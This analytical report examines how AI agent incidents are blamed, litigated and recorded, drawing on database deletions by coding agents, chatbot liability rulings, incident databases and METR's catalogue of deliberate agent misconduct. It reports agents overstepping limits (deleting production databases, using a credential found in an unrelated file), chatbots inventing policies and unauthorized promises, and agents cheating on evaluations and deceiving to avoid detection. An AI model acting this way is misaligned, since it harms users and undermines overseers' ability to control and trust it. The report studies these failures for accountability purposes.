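Three smaller cases each involve one customer or one website, which makes it easier to separate what people got wrong from what the agent did.

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a company founder's production database. Wang and colleagues quote the agent's statement that it had acted "without permission during an active code and action freeze", a period in which nobody is supposed to change anything. The founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete. Leaving the agent able to change live data during the freeze was a deployment error. If the founder had told the agent about the freeze, the agent also overreached.

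In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its production database. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the data in nine seconds. The agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential problem. According to The Daily WTF, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume and recreating it. It used an access token it had found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes that the company had created the token only to add and remove web domains and did not know it could also delete data.

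Railway, the hosting company, agrees with much of this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes for Railway that the token had the widest access available and that the company's design hadn't made the narrower options obvious. Deletions made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but those made by software took effect immediately. Abdelwahab also says that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Railway later recovered the data.

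The danger wasn't new. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asks for help with a volume deleted on April 13. A Railway employee replies that such deletions are immediate and permanent. The thread doesn't establish whether an agent was involved, so it supports the view that Railway's software was risky for everyone.

The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar loss in 2026 while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to update a website. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify which systems were real and which it could safely delete. The agent was supposed to clean up duplicates but destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote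 that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

| Case | Deployment error | Overreach | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could change live data during a freeze | Yes, if it had been told of the freeze | Its statement admits the deletion; this can't show whether its other statements were true |
| PocketOS | A token with excessive powers was on disk, and deletion was immediate | Yes, it used a credential meant for something else to delete data unasked | None in Railway's account |
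| Grigorev | The laptop was set up wrongly, and nobody checked each step | No sign of any | None in Nolan's account |

A useful test is whether the agent would still have *attempted* the deletion if people had set things up correctly. If Grigorev's laptop had been configured correctly, his agent would probably have removed the duplicates and stopped. With a narrower token, the PocketOS agent would probably still have searched for a credential and tried to delete the volume, but Railway's software would have blocked the deletion.

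The agent in the PocketOS case may still have made an honest error by wrongly believing that the volume held nothing important. Abdelwahab writes that agents often poorly understand the difference between test and production systems. Such an error would explain the deletion better than it would explain the borrowed token.

### What a confession is worth

The Replit agent admitted what it had done, and Crane also asked his agent for an explanation afterward. Such statements are weak evidence about causes. A language model writes its answer from the conversation so far. It can read its earlier actions there, as a reviewer could, but it has no dependable access to whatever produced them. If the user has already said that the agent broke a rule, the agent is likely to apologize for breaking it whether or not the accusation is fair.

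The factual parts of a confession are still useful because a reviewer can check them. In the Replit case, "during a freeze" should match an earlier message from the founder, and "deleted" should match a command in the log. If both are there, the reviewer no longer needs the confession. The agent's explanation of why it acted has no matching log entry. To test it, a reviewer could restore the conversation to the same point and ask the agent for its reasons several times, in neutral and hostile tones. If the explanation changes with the tone, it isn't worth recording as a cause.

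### Why engineers prefer a cause they can fix

A blameless review like Google's shouldn't end at "user error", because its writers have to ask why a sensible person could cause so much damage. For Amazon's December outage, the answer includes the broad role and the missing second approval. Amazon says its own process, Correction of Error, is also meant for learning from incidents, including those that didn't affect customers. Amazon's public statement was a reply to a newspaper, and its internal review may be much more detailed.

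The method works less well for an agent's conduct. Even reviewers who don't assume the agent meant well may treat it as a tool and ask only which control failed to contain it. They can then write a careful, useful review without asking whether the agent went beyond its task.

Engineers have a practical reason to concentrate on controls, since a company that rents a model can't retrain it but can change a permission the same afternoon. Railway extended its 48-hour recovery period to deletions made by software. Its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) explains that this protects customers from "a runaway script or an overeager agent". Railway didn't need to work out which of the two was responsible. A change like this is probably a better way to prevent another lost database than a long investigation of the agent's reasoning.

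But a recovery period for deleted volumes only protects against deletion. An agent that searches unrelated files for credentials could use the next one it finds to email customers or change prices. A review that records only "deletion was immediate" gives the next team no reason to check for this behavior.

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes a stricter arrangement on Amazon's Kiro team, in which an agent investigates alarms and leaves the decision to the engineer on call. It once produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes in the middle of the night. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls. Somarouthu considers these safe and says the team can put controls on the rest. Such controls would have stopped a deletion like Kiro's in December. Reads aren't always harmless, though, as the PocketOS agent got its token by reading a file.

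### Who benefits from each explanation

Amazon developed Kiro, was using it, and ran the service that went down. It also sells Kiro by subscription, and Engadget reports that its leadership wanted 80% of employees to use the tool every week. Blaming "misconfigured access controls" therefore does Amazon much less commercial harm than saying that its agent deletes live systems. Quinn (2026), a critic who advises companies on their AWS bills, notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Amazon published two rebuttals in three weeks. Quinn can't recall it ever doing this over a routine outage and accuses it of defending its AI's reputation by letting its engineers take the blame.

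This is opinion, and part of it has a simpler explanation, which is that newspapers rarely give a routine outage a headline that the company considers false. An explanation can also be right even if the person giving it has a stake in it, and the newspaper's sources may have had a stake too. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's push for Kiro annoyed engineers who would rather use competing tools, and those engineers might be quicker to blame Kiro.

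Those assigning blame in the PocketOS case had similar interests. Crane blamed "systemic failures", which spreads the responsibility to his suppliers. Abdelwahab admits faults in Railway's product but also recommends the company's own agent and connection tools, claiming that their predefined functions make it impossible for an agent to go rogue. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Grigorev is the most convincing of those who assigned blame because he blamed himself and had little to gain from it, though he could have been too generous to the agent.

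Ezell and colleagues blame uncertainty about liability for some incidents going unrecorded, and it may also affect how companies word the reviews they do write. A customer's lawyer might later ask for a review, so a company may prefer to write "we gave the role too many permissions", which describes a problem it has already fixed, rather than "the agent acted outside its task, and we don't know why", which describes one it may still have. This motive is plausible, but none of the published accounts of these cases shows a lawyer changing a stated cause.

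### Restarts and latency events

Public disputes over whether the user or the agent was at fault may be the exception. Sayali Patil, an engineer who has worked on infrastructure at Cisco and Splunk, claims in a guest post for VentureBeat that most organizations have no incident category for an agent that starts a chain of failures. According to Patil, they log a service restart, a slowdown or an overloaded set of connections, and the agent is "invisible in the postmortem".

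Patil describes a scenario in which an agent that repairs faults detects a slow service and restarts it. The agent lacks the information that three related services are handling peak traffic, that their shared connections are 87% full, and that a database they depend on is rebuilding an index. After the restart, a rush of waiting requests overwhelms the recovering service, and the failure spreads. Three teams then argue about whether the agent or the infrastructure was at fault.

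The claim is plausible, and Patil has relevant experience, but the post contains no count of mislabeled incidents and no sample of reviews that a reader could check. The agent in the example also tries to fix a fault with incomplete information, which is an honest error or a deployment error rather than misbehavior. Even if Patil is right that agents disappear from incident logs, many of the missing cases would be errors of this kind.

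A company could test the claim on its own systems with little effort. It would match the times of last year's restarts and slowdowns against the agent's tool calls and count how many followed an agent's action within a few minutes. Someone would then read the transcripts from those cases, since an agent that repairs faults will often be active during outages it didn't cause.

The result could also correct the ROI figures. Nolan quotes David Loker of the code review company CodeRabbit, who says companies can easily measure how much more code they produce with AI but not what happens afterward. The usual productivity measures leave out rollbacks and cleanup time. In a July 2025 survey that Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior engineers said fixing AI output used up most of the time they had saved. If an incident is logged only as "service restart", the time spent fixing it won't count against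 the agent's ROI.

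## Chatbot liability cases: what courts ask and what they leave unasked

When a company's software misleads a customer, the customer can sue, and the company then has to explain itself to outsiders, which rarely happens after a failed pilot or an internal outage review. Most of the cases so far concern chatbots that answer questions and usually do little else. Such a chatbot can misstate the company's rules or make an unauthorized promise, but it can't delete a database.

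### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people traveling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to the airline's policy, which didn't allow customers to apply after completing their trip.

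Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two one-way flights and applied for a partial refund within a week of the first booking. The airline refused, but an employee later admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

Air Canada argued before the small claims tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that this amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The phrase is his, though some later accounts attribute it to the airline. Rivers called the argument "remarkable" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

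The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

| What Moffatt had to prove | Why Rivers accepted it |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | The airline was selling a service to Moffatt |
| The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | It conflicted with the airline's own policy page |
| The airline made the statement negligently | It hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
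| Moffatt reasonably relied on it | Customers had no reason to know which part of the website was right |
| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price |

Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, for a total of $812.02.

None of these findings depends on why the chatbot gave that answer. Even the finding of negligence concerned the airline's care, not how the chatbot worked. An employee may have written the reply years earlier, before the policy changed. A language model may have made up a plausible rule, or learned that customers give better ratings to a chatbot that offers refunds. The last would be specification gaming and the others ordinary mistakes, but Moffatt would have lost $650.88 in each case.

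The chatbot may well have been repeating an employee's outdated text. According to National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an airline spokesperson said the chatbot dated from before generative AI became available. The tribunal heard no evidence about what kind of program it was. So the best-known chatbot liability case shows that a chatbot gave a customer false information, but provides no evidence that it aimed to deceive. The same answer also linked to the correct policy, which makes an attempt to mislead less likely.

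In a message to a legal mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially. That criticism is fair, but a dispute over a few hundred dollars hardly needed deeper analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case without an oral hearing.

Air Canada never submitted its own figure for the bereavement fare, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, meaning he assumed the missing evidence wouldn't have helped the airline. He accepted Moffatt's figure of $380 per flight. A tribunal could treat a missing chatbot log the same way, in which case the company would lose without anyone having read the log.

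### Three false answers, each with an offer to book

A German court reached a similar result, although the company told it that nobody could establish the cause. The company, Aesthetify, offers cosmetic treatments, and its two managing directors appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, the chatbot on its website confirmed, when asked, that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In reply to two more questions, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and in "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles don't exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued and published the judgment, which quotes all three answers, each ending with an offer to book an appointment.

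Aesthetify called the chatbot's answers a regrettable technical mistake. It argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, and that no one could tell whether the answers came from the wording of the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some combination of these. It also said a contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own texts. Both sides agreed that those texts contained no false claims about the directors' titles.

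The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify on May 12, 2026, under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct. The judges held that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control. As proof, they cited how easily Aesthetify had stopped the false answers after the complaint. It had added an instruction to reply neutrally to any question containing the German word for a medical specialist, and a filter that suppressed the word in replies. The company must pay €260 toward the association's costs and faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each further violation. The lawyer Marian Klingebiel concludes in *Liability for AI* (2026) that even a chatbot trained only on accurate data leaves its operator liable. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June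 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal.

The judges wrote that the company should have foreseen that its chatbot might "hallucinate", the usual term for a model making up something plausible. They didn't have to determine whether it had. The three booking offers suggest that the chatbot may instead have flattered the doctors because it was supposed to win appointments. Or its instructions may simply have told it to end every reply with an offer.

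A reviewer could test this by asking the chatbot many factual questions, some where a false answer would attract customers and some where it would put them off. If errors were equally common in both groups, hallucination would be the better explanation. Aesthetify's filter works the same way whichever explanation is right, and it wouldn't stop the chatbot from exaggerating how many operations the doctors had performed.

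The Regional Court of Munich has ruled similarly on search results. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* reports a temporary injunction that bars Google from spreading false statements about two publishers in its AI-generated summaries. TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* explains that the court based the injunction on a company's right to protection from false factual claims about it.

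### Promises that nobody authorized

In China, the developer of a general-purpose chatbot won its case. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) describes how a Mr. Liang asked the chatbot about university admissions in 2025 and got false information about a campus. Sixth Tone reports that the chatbot made up the campus and kept repeating the claim after Liang objected. It then offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

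The court dismissed the claim. It held that an AI system can't make a binding promise on its own, that the developer hadn't used the chatbot to express any intention to pay, and that Liang couldn't reasonably rely on such an offer. For the false information, the court required proof that the developer was at fault. It found that the developer had displayed clear warnings and applied the industry's usual safeguards.

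The chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan to a stranger without permission looks like overreach, and the lack of permission helped clear the company of liability. The court examined the developer's precautions in some detail. A safety researcher would want to know why the chatbot kept repeating its claim, but the published accounts don't explain this, and the judgment itself isn't public.

*The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts how a shop's chatbot generated a coupon for 80% off, although it had no authority to give discounts. The customer placed a large order and paid a deposit. The owner then canceled the order and refunded the deposit. The story comes from a Reddit post, so it's weak evidence, but it illustrates the doctrine of apparent authority, under which a company may have to honor an unauthorized promise if it gave the customer good reason to think its agent could make one. A judge would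 therefore focus on what the customer believed, and could decide the case without learning whether the chatbot had been told not to give discounts.

Regulators can close a case with even less inquiry into causes. Italy's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek, Mistral and the company behind NOVA AI had properly warned users about hallucinations. PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations* explains that the authority relied on the law against unfair commercial practices, since choosing even a free chatbot counts as a commercial decision. According to *Italy closes antitrust probes into AI firms after commitments on hallucination risks* (2026), the authority ended the cases after the companies agreed to inform users better. DeepSeek also promised to invest in reducing hallucinations but acknowledged that current technology can't prevent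 them entirely.

### A made-up login policy

Many disputes never reach a judge or a regulator. In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor began logging users out when they switched devices. Some users who contacted customer support got a reply from "Sam", who called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that no such policy existed and that Sam was a chatbot. One of its emails, which eWeek quotes from a deleted Reddit post, described "one device per subscription" as a core security feature. As the story spread, users reported canceling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell apologized for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts.

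Ars Technica (2025) contrasts Cursor, which admitted the error and made amends, with Air Canada, which disputed its responsibility. Cursor's response was better for its customers, but it also meant that none of them had to prove anything, and the company never published what information the chatbot had when it wrote the emails.

That information would determine how to label the failure. If the chatbot retrieved an old help page with a one-device limit, the failure was a deployment error, because someone had left outdated data where the chatbot could find it. If its help pages allowed several devices, it contradicted its own sources. It may also have found nothing and made up an answer, which a target for closing tickets quickly could have encouraged. Truell's phrase "incorrect response" could describe any of these cases.

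One angry user called it deceptive to give a chatbot a human name without labeling it as a chatbot. The complaint is reasonable, but it concerns a choice people made and isn't evidence of the chatbot's aims. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists the intent as "Unintentional", but software assigned that classification, and the entry contains three news reports and no transcript.

### What stays out of the public record

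Lawsuits do make some facts public. Without Moffatt's claim, the chatbot's wording and the employee's admission would have stayed in a few people's email, and the Hamm judgment even describes how the company repaired its chatbot. Judgments also settle who pays, which is what the customer wanted. But a researcher who collected such rulings would find the terms "negligent misrepresentation", "misleading commercial conduct" and "lack of reasonable care", each of which can describe an honest error, a gamed target or a deliberate falsehood. In Moffatt's case, the company would probably record the $812.02 under refunds or legal costs.

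A settlement can keep even the basic facts private, because the two sides often agree on a payment before anyone has had to hand over evidence, and they may promise each other confidentiality. In National Magazine, the lawyer Barry Sookman wonders whether Air Canada would have done better to settle, and adds that it may have tried.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers and, in many countries, documents prepared mainly for a lawsuit. It doesn't normally cover records that exist for other reasons, so a company can't hide an ordinary transcript by emailing it to a lawyer. But when lawyers hire an engineer to read the transcript and explain what the agent did, they can often keep that explanation secret. The transcript itself stays in the company's files unless a law requires the company to report the incident or an opponent demands the transcript,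 which few people would do over $812.

A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records that it might otherwise delete after 30 days.

### Whether liability is enough

A lawyer could reply that courts don't need to know any of this, because an employer is liable for a clerk who misleads a customer whether the clerk was lying or confused. That liability gives the employer good reason to find out which. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The UK competition regulator, the CMA, already tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are as responsible for an AI agent as for an employee. It warns of fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and advises having an experienced person regularly review the agent's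 exchanges with customers. A company that follows this advice will have someone reading transcripts before anything goes wrong.

This is a good argument, but the incentive depends on the sums involved. Suppose an engineer who costs $800 a day needs two days to read the transcripts and rerun the conversation. That $1,600 is about twice the award in Moffatt, and a word filter is cheaper. A company that expects many such claims, or a €250,000 fine, has more reason to investigate. Even then, it most urgently needs to stop the chatbot from repeating the statement the court prohibited. Aesthetify did this while maintaining that nobody could determine the cause.

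Lawsuits between companies are more likely to uncover causes. Meghan Bridges, a litigation lawyer quoted in National Magazine, expects a company sued over a defective AI product would bring the developer into the case. Another lawyer, Kirsten Thompson, compares such a dispute to an employer and a staffing agency blaming each other for a bad temp. To divide the blame, a court would want to know whether the model had failed to follow a clear instruction or never received one.

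California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm" but still lets them present evidence about causation and comparative fault, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no US decision like the ones in Canada and Germany.

Liability gives companies little additional reason to investigate failed pilots. The invented furniture company paid the full $30,000 for rechecking its agent's work, so it already had the motive that a damages award is supposed to create. Its finance team still wrote "output quality below expectations". Customers could have forced an inquiry into the agent's behavior only by suing, and few people sue over a desk complaint that was closed too early.

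## What incident databases record and what they miss

Few people sue when an agent closes their complaint too early, but they could report it to a public incident database for free. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on 1,200 incidents from AIID, 1,478 from AIAAIC and 7,027 from the OECD monitor, all reported in the news media. If misbehavior in failed pilots regularly became public, some of it should be in these databases.

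### How a failure gets into a database

An AIID entry starts with a document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. Someone submits it through an online form, with its address, title, authors, dates and full text. An editor either attaches it to an existing incident or creates a new one, with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters. The other main fields name the alleged developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the AI systems involved. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask before they create an incident:

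- Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
- Can the editor identify an AI system?
- Did that system help cause the harm?
- Was there harm or credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The furniture company's pilot is a traceable episode with an identifiable agent, and the complaints wouldn't have been closed early without the agent. Financial loss counts as harm, and the company spent $30,000 on rechecking. An editor might still see a prematurely closed complaint as ordinary friction, which the guide excludes along with routine downtime. But the pilot clearly doesn't meet the evidence requirement, because AIID records allegations that are publicly documented, and the only account of this pilot is in the company's files.

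Good supervision can also keep a pilot out of the database. Atherton and McGregor exclude model errors that stay inside testing or private drafting, so an agent wouldn't be recorded if people corrected all its false replies before sending them. Near harm counts only if something independent of the system prevented the damage. If an agent tries to issue a refund without approval and the payment software blocks it, a built-in safeguard has worked as designed, and there is usually no incident to record. This rule is sensible for a database of harms, but it leaves out attempts that a researcher looking for overreach would want to see.

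Other definitions are broader. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts any event that caused real-world harm or could have caused it, so the blocked refund could count if the company disclosed it. The paper also notes that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

According to Wang and colleagues, an AIAAIC entry summarizes a case and links to media reports about it. According to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), databases such as AIID and AIAAIC differ so much in structure and level of detail that their data is hard to combine. The OECD monitor collects news articles, and software writes at least some of the text in its records. One record, OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps*, covers a security company's warning that businesses are adopting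 agents faster than they can control them. The monitor classifies it as a "hazard" because the article describes possible future harm and no actual incident. Since the monitor depends on news articles, it would have no record of a real pilot that a company quietly stopped.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes four filters between a harmful event and a database. Someone has to recognize the harm as an AI failure, the information has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. The losses multiply. To use invented percentages, suppose people recognize 20% of 1,000 harmful agent failures as AI failures, and 5% of those get reported. If the database picks up half of the reports and half of those fit its definition, it will contain two or three of the 1,000 failures.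 A company that blames a failed pilot on high review costs may never recognize an AI failure, in which case the event is lost at the first filter.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues expect journalists to favor incidents that are novel, emotive or clearly harmful, and to pass over technical ones in which nobody dies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that harms which build up slowly rarely produce a single event to report. Its examples are psychological, such as growing dependency, but the same is true of twelve weeks of reopened complaints. Daniel Atherton told TIME that journalists cover only some incidents and that people don't submit all of those to AIID.

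### Labels for misbehavior and malfunction

AIID's basic record doesn't distinguish an agent that misbehaved from one that malfunctioned. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out speculation about motives, which is reasonable when the evidence is a news article. They suggest thinking about incidents in terms of misuse, failure and security. "Misuse" means people using AI to cause harm. "Failure" covers anything harmful that a system does contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations, so an agent that games a target and one that misreads an invoice would both count as failures.

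The AI Incident Database also hosts classification schemes developed by other researchers, and one of them, MIT's risk categories, distinguishes misbehavior from lack of capability. Subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", includes reward hacking and deception, while subdomain 7.3 is "lack of capability or robustness". Of the 988 classified incidents, 261 are in the wider domain of AI safety, failures and limitations, and 253 of those are in 7.3. At most eight are therefore in 7.1, and some of those eight may belong to three other subdomains.

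The incident labels don't establish that misbehavior makes up less than 1% of AI failures. Many of the incidents involve scams, or older systems such as face recognition that could not misreport their work. Software assigned the labels from reports that rarely include a transcript, and without one, an agent that gamed a target looks like one that was bad at its job. A made-up company policy could also be filed under "false or misleading information", which has 105 incidents. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes a newer language model pipeline that has classified 1,600 AIID incidents. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the "overwhelming majority" of those in the safety domain are still labeled as lack of capability or robustness.

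Another scheme, Goals, Methods, and Failures, deals with technical causes. News reports often lack technical details, so annotators mark each cause as "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it. According to the AI Incident Database, the most common known causes are failure to generalize (68 incidents), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), biased data distributions (39) and the risk of generating misinformation (36). "Unsafe exposure or access" might cover both an agent that used a borrowed credential and a database that someone left open to the internet. Ezell and colleagues cite a chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities, where the recorded cause was "distributional bias". They consider such labels useful for spotting trends, but a company couldn't use this one to work out what to repair.

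| Record or scheme | What it classifies | Does it separate misbehavior from malfunction? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID's basic record | The event, the organizations and systems involved, and who was harmed | No |
| MIT's risk categories, in AIID | The type of risk, who or what caused it, intent and timing | Yes, but software assigns the labels |
| Goals, Methods, and Failures, in AIID | The system's purpose, its technology and technical causes of failure | Not in its five most common known causes |
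| AIAAIC's harm categories | Nine types of harm | No |
| OECD monitor | Type of harm, industry, business function and the system's task, among others | No |

### A study of 695 agent incidents

Wang and colleagues went back to the news reports behind incident database entries and classified what had gone wrong between agents and people. They began with 3,754 records as of June 17, 2026, including 2,249 from AIAAIC and 1,505 from AIID. They searched these for the names of 98 agent products, the databases' own "agentic" tags, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". This produced 979 records, or 950 after removing duplicates.

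Two of the researchers then checked each candidate against its sources. They excluded 135 because the system wasn't an agent, 52 because it caused no actual failure or harm, and 68 because the harm didn't arise between the agent and the people using or encountering it. They kept 695 incidents. The search missed some, since 23 of 280 randomly chosen records from outside the 979 also qualified. At that rate, the remaining 2,775 records contain about 230 more.

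The researchers described what had broken down in 200 incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups more than sixteen times to arrive at 12 failure modes. An incident can have more than one.

| Failure mode | Incidents | Of these, at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went further than the user understood they had delegated (boundary violation) | 261 | 91 |
| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 224 | 40 |
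| Nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or people (undetected failure) | 152 | 38 |
| Users didn't know they were dealing with an AI, or in what role | 88 | 25 |
| Users couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| People saw the failure too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
| The agent's behavior drifted over time | 56 | 13 |
| Users became dependent on the agent | 54 | 5 |
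| Permission given for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 28 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or correct the result | 42 | 20 |
| Users couldn't see what the agent was doing | 38 | 19 |

Two researchers independently classified 139 of the incidents, and their agreement was good. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the 12 modes, with 0.89 for boundary violations and 0.80 for undetected failures. Both researchers relied on the same news reports, however, so errors in those reports would make both sets of classifications wrong.

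Boundary violations, the category closest to overreach, are the most common failure in the study. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. But the study's definition of an agent includes chatbots and image generators, and 170 of the 261 violations occurred at low autonomy, with a person involved at each step. In one of these, a student asked an image generator for a more professional headshot, and it lightened her skin and gave her blue eyes. That went beyond her request, but biased training data is a more likely cause than an agent exceeding its authority.

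The study has no separate category for specification gaming or deception. Wang and colleagues based every mode on observable evidence and avoided inferring intentions, so false statements by agents are spread across several modes. Chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists are classified under unclear roles. Snapchat's chatbot told a user that it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's, and the study classifies this as a boundary violation.

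Somebody eventually noticed each of the 152 undetected failures, or there would be no news report. The consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a A$440,000 report containing made-up references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. An academic outside the firm noticed them after the report came out. Outsiders can't catch such errors when a company circulates an agent's report only among its own managers.

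A few of the incidents resemble failed company projects. An Australian telecommunications firm's bot repeatedly sent technicians out by mistake, even as employees tried to stop it, allegedly at a cost of millions. Claude ran a vending business at the Wall Street Journal, where customers talked it into giving away stock and setting prices to zero, and the business went broke in three weeks. The vending case is almost a failed pilot with a public record of what the agent did, but a newspaper is far more likely than a furniture company to publish such a failure. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that failures caught inside organizations rarely appear in their data, and they don't treat their counts as estimates of how common each failure is.

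They also list information that neither database records:

- how autonomously the agent was working
- how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm
- whether it had to stop for approval at any point
- whether anyone could undo the result
- who bore the consequences

The last complaint seems too strong for AIID, which has a field for harmed parties. Recording the other missing details would help a reviewer considerably. For example, if the record shows that an agent took 40 actions without supervision, a reviewer knows to look for the cause in those actions.

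### Estimating what both databases missed

Researchers can use the overlap between two databases to estimate how many events are in neither. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch has marks.

Wang and colleagues found 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in the title, and only six appeared in both databases. So AIAAIC had six of AIID's 16, or 37.5%. If it has the same share of all such events, then its 20 incidents are 37.5% of the total:

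*N* = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

Together, the databases contain 30 different events, so about 23 would be missing from both. With only six matches, the total could be anywhere from about 30 to about 70 from sampling error alone.

The calculation assumes that an event's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. This is false if both rely on the press. Suppose 400 agent failures occur, journalists report 40 of them, and each database independently picks up half of those. Each will have 20 incidents, with ten in common, and the formula gives (20 × 20) / 10 = 40. This is the number of failures that journalists reported, and it excludes the other 360. The estimate can be too low even for reported failures, since the ones that get the most coverage are the most likely to reach both databases.

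Differences in wording could instead raise the estimate. AIAAIC's title for the Replit deletion, "AI coding assistant deletes company database", doesn't contain the word "agent". If the researchers compared only the two lists of titles, they would have missed some matches, and fewer matches produce a higher estimate. This effect is small compared with that of relying on the press. A pilot that nobody publicized has almost no chance of being in either database, so the estimate would be 53 whether companies had kept ten or 10,000 such pilots private.

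### A catalogue of deliberate misconduct

AIID's editors select events by the harm they caused, while METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* selects them by what the agent did. It contained 44 incidents by June 2026, and METR judged that in each one an agent had deliberately acted against its user's intentions. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misconduct.

METR scores each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists an active investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then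 ranks the incidents within each tier, judging overreach by how hard it would be for a person to do the same thing and deception by how hard the conduct would be to discover reliably.

In 25 of the 44 incidents, the agent both overreached and deceived. In five, it took active steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. If agents in company pilots behave similarly, a reviewer with the transcripts should be able to find the misconduct.

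Almost none of the catalogue comes from ordinary companies. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer publishes about a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. The remaining two came anonymously from the large developers in METR's risk assessment.

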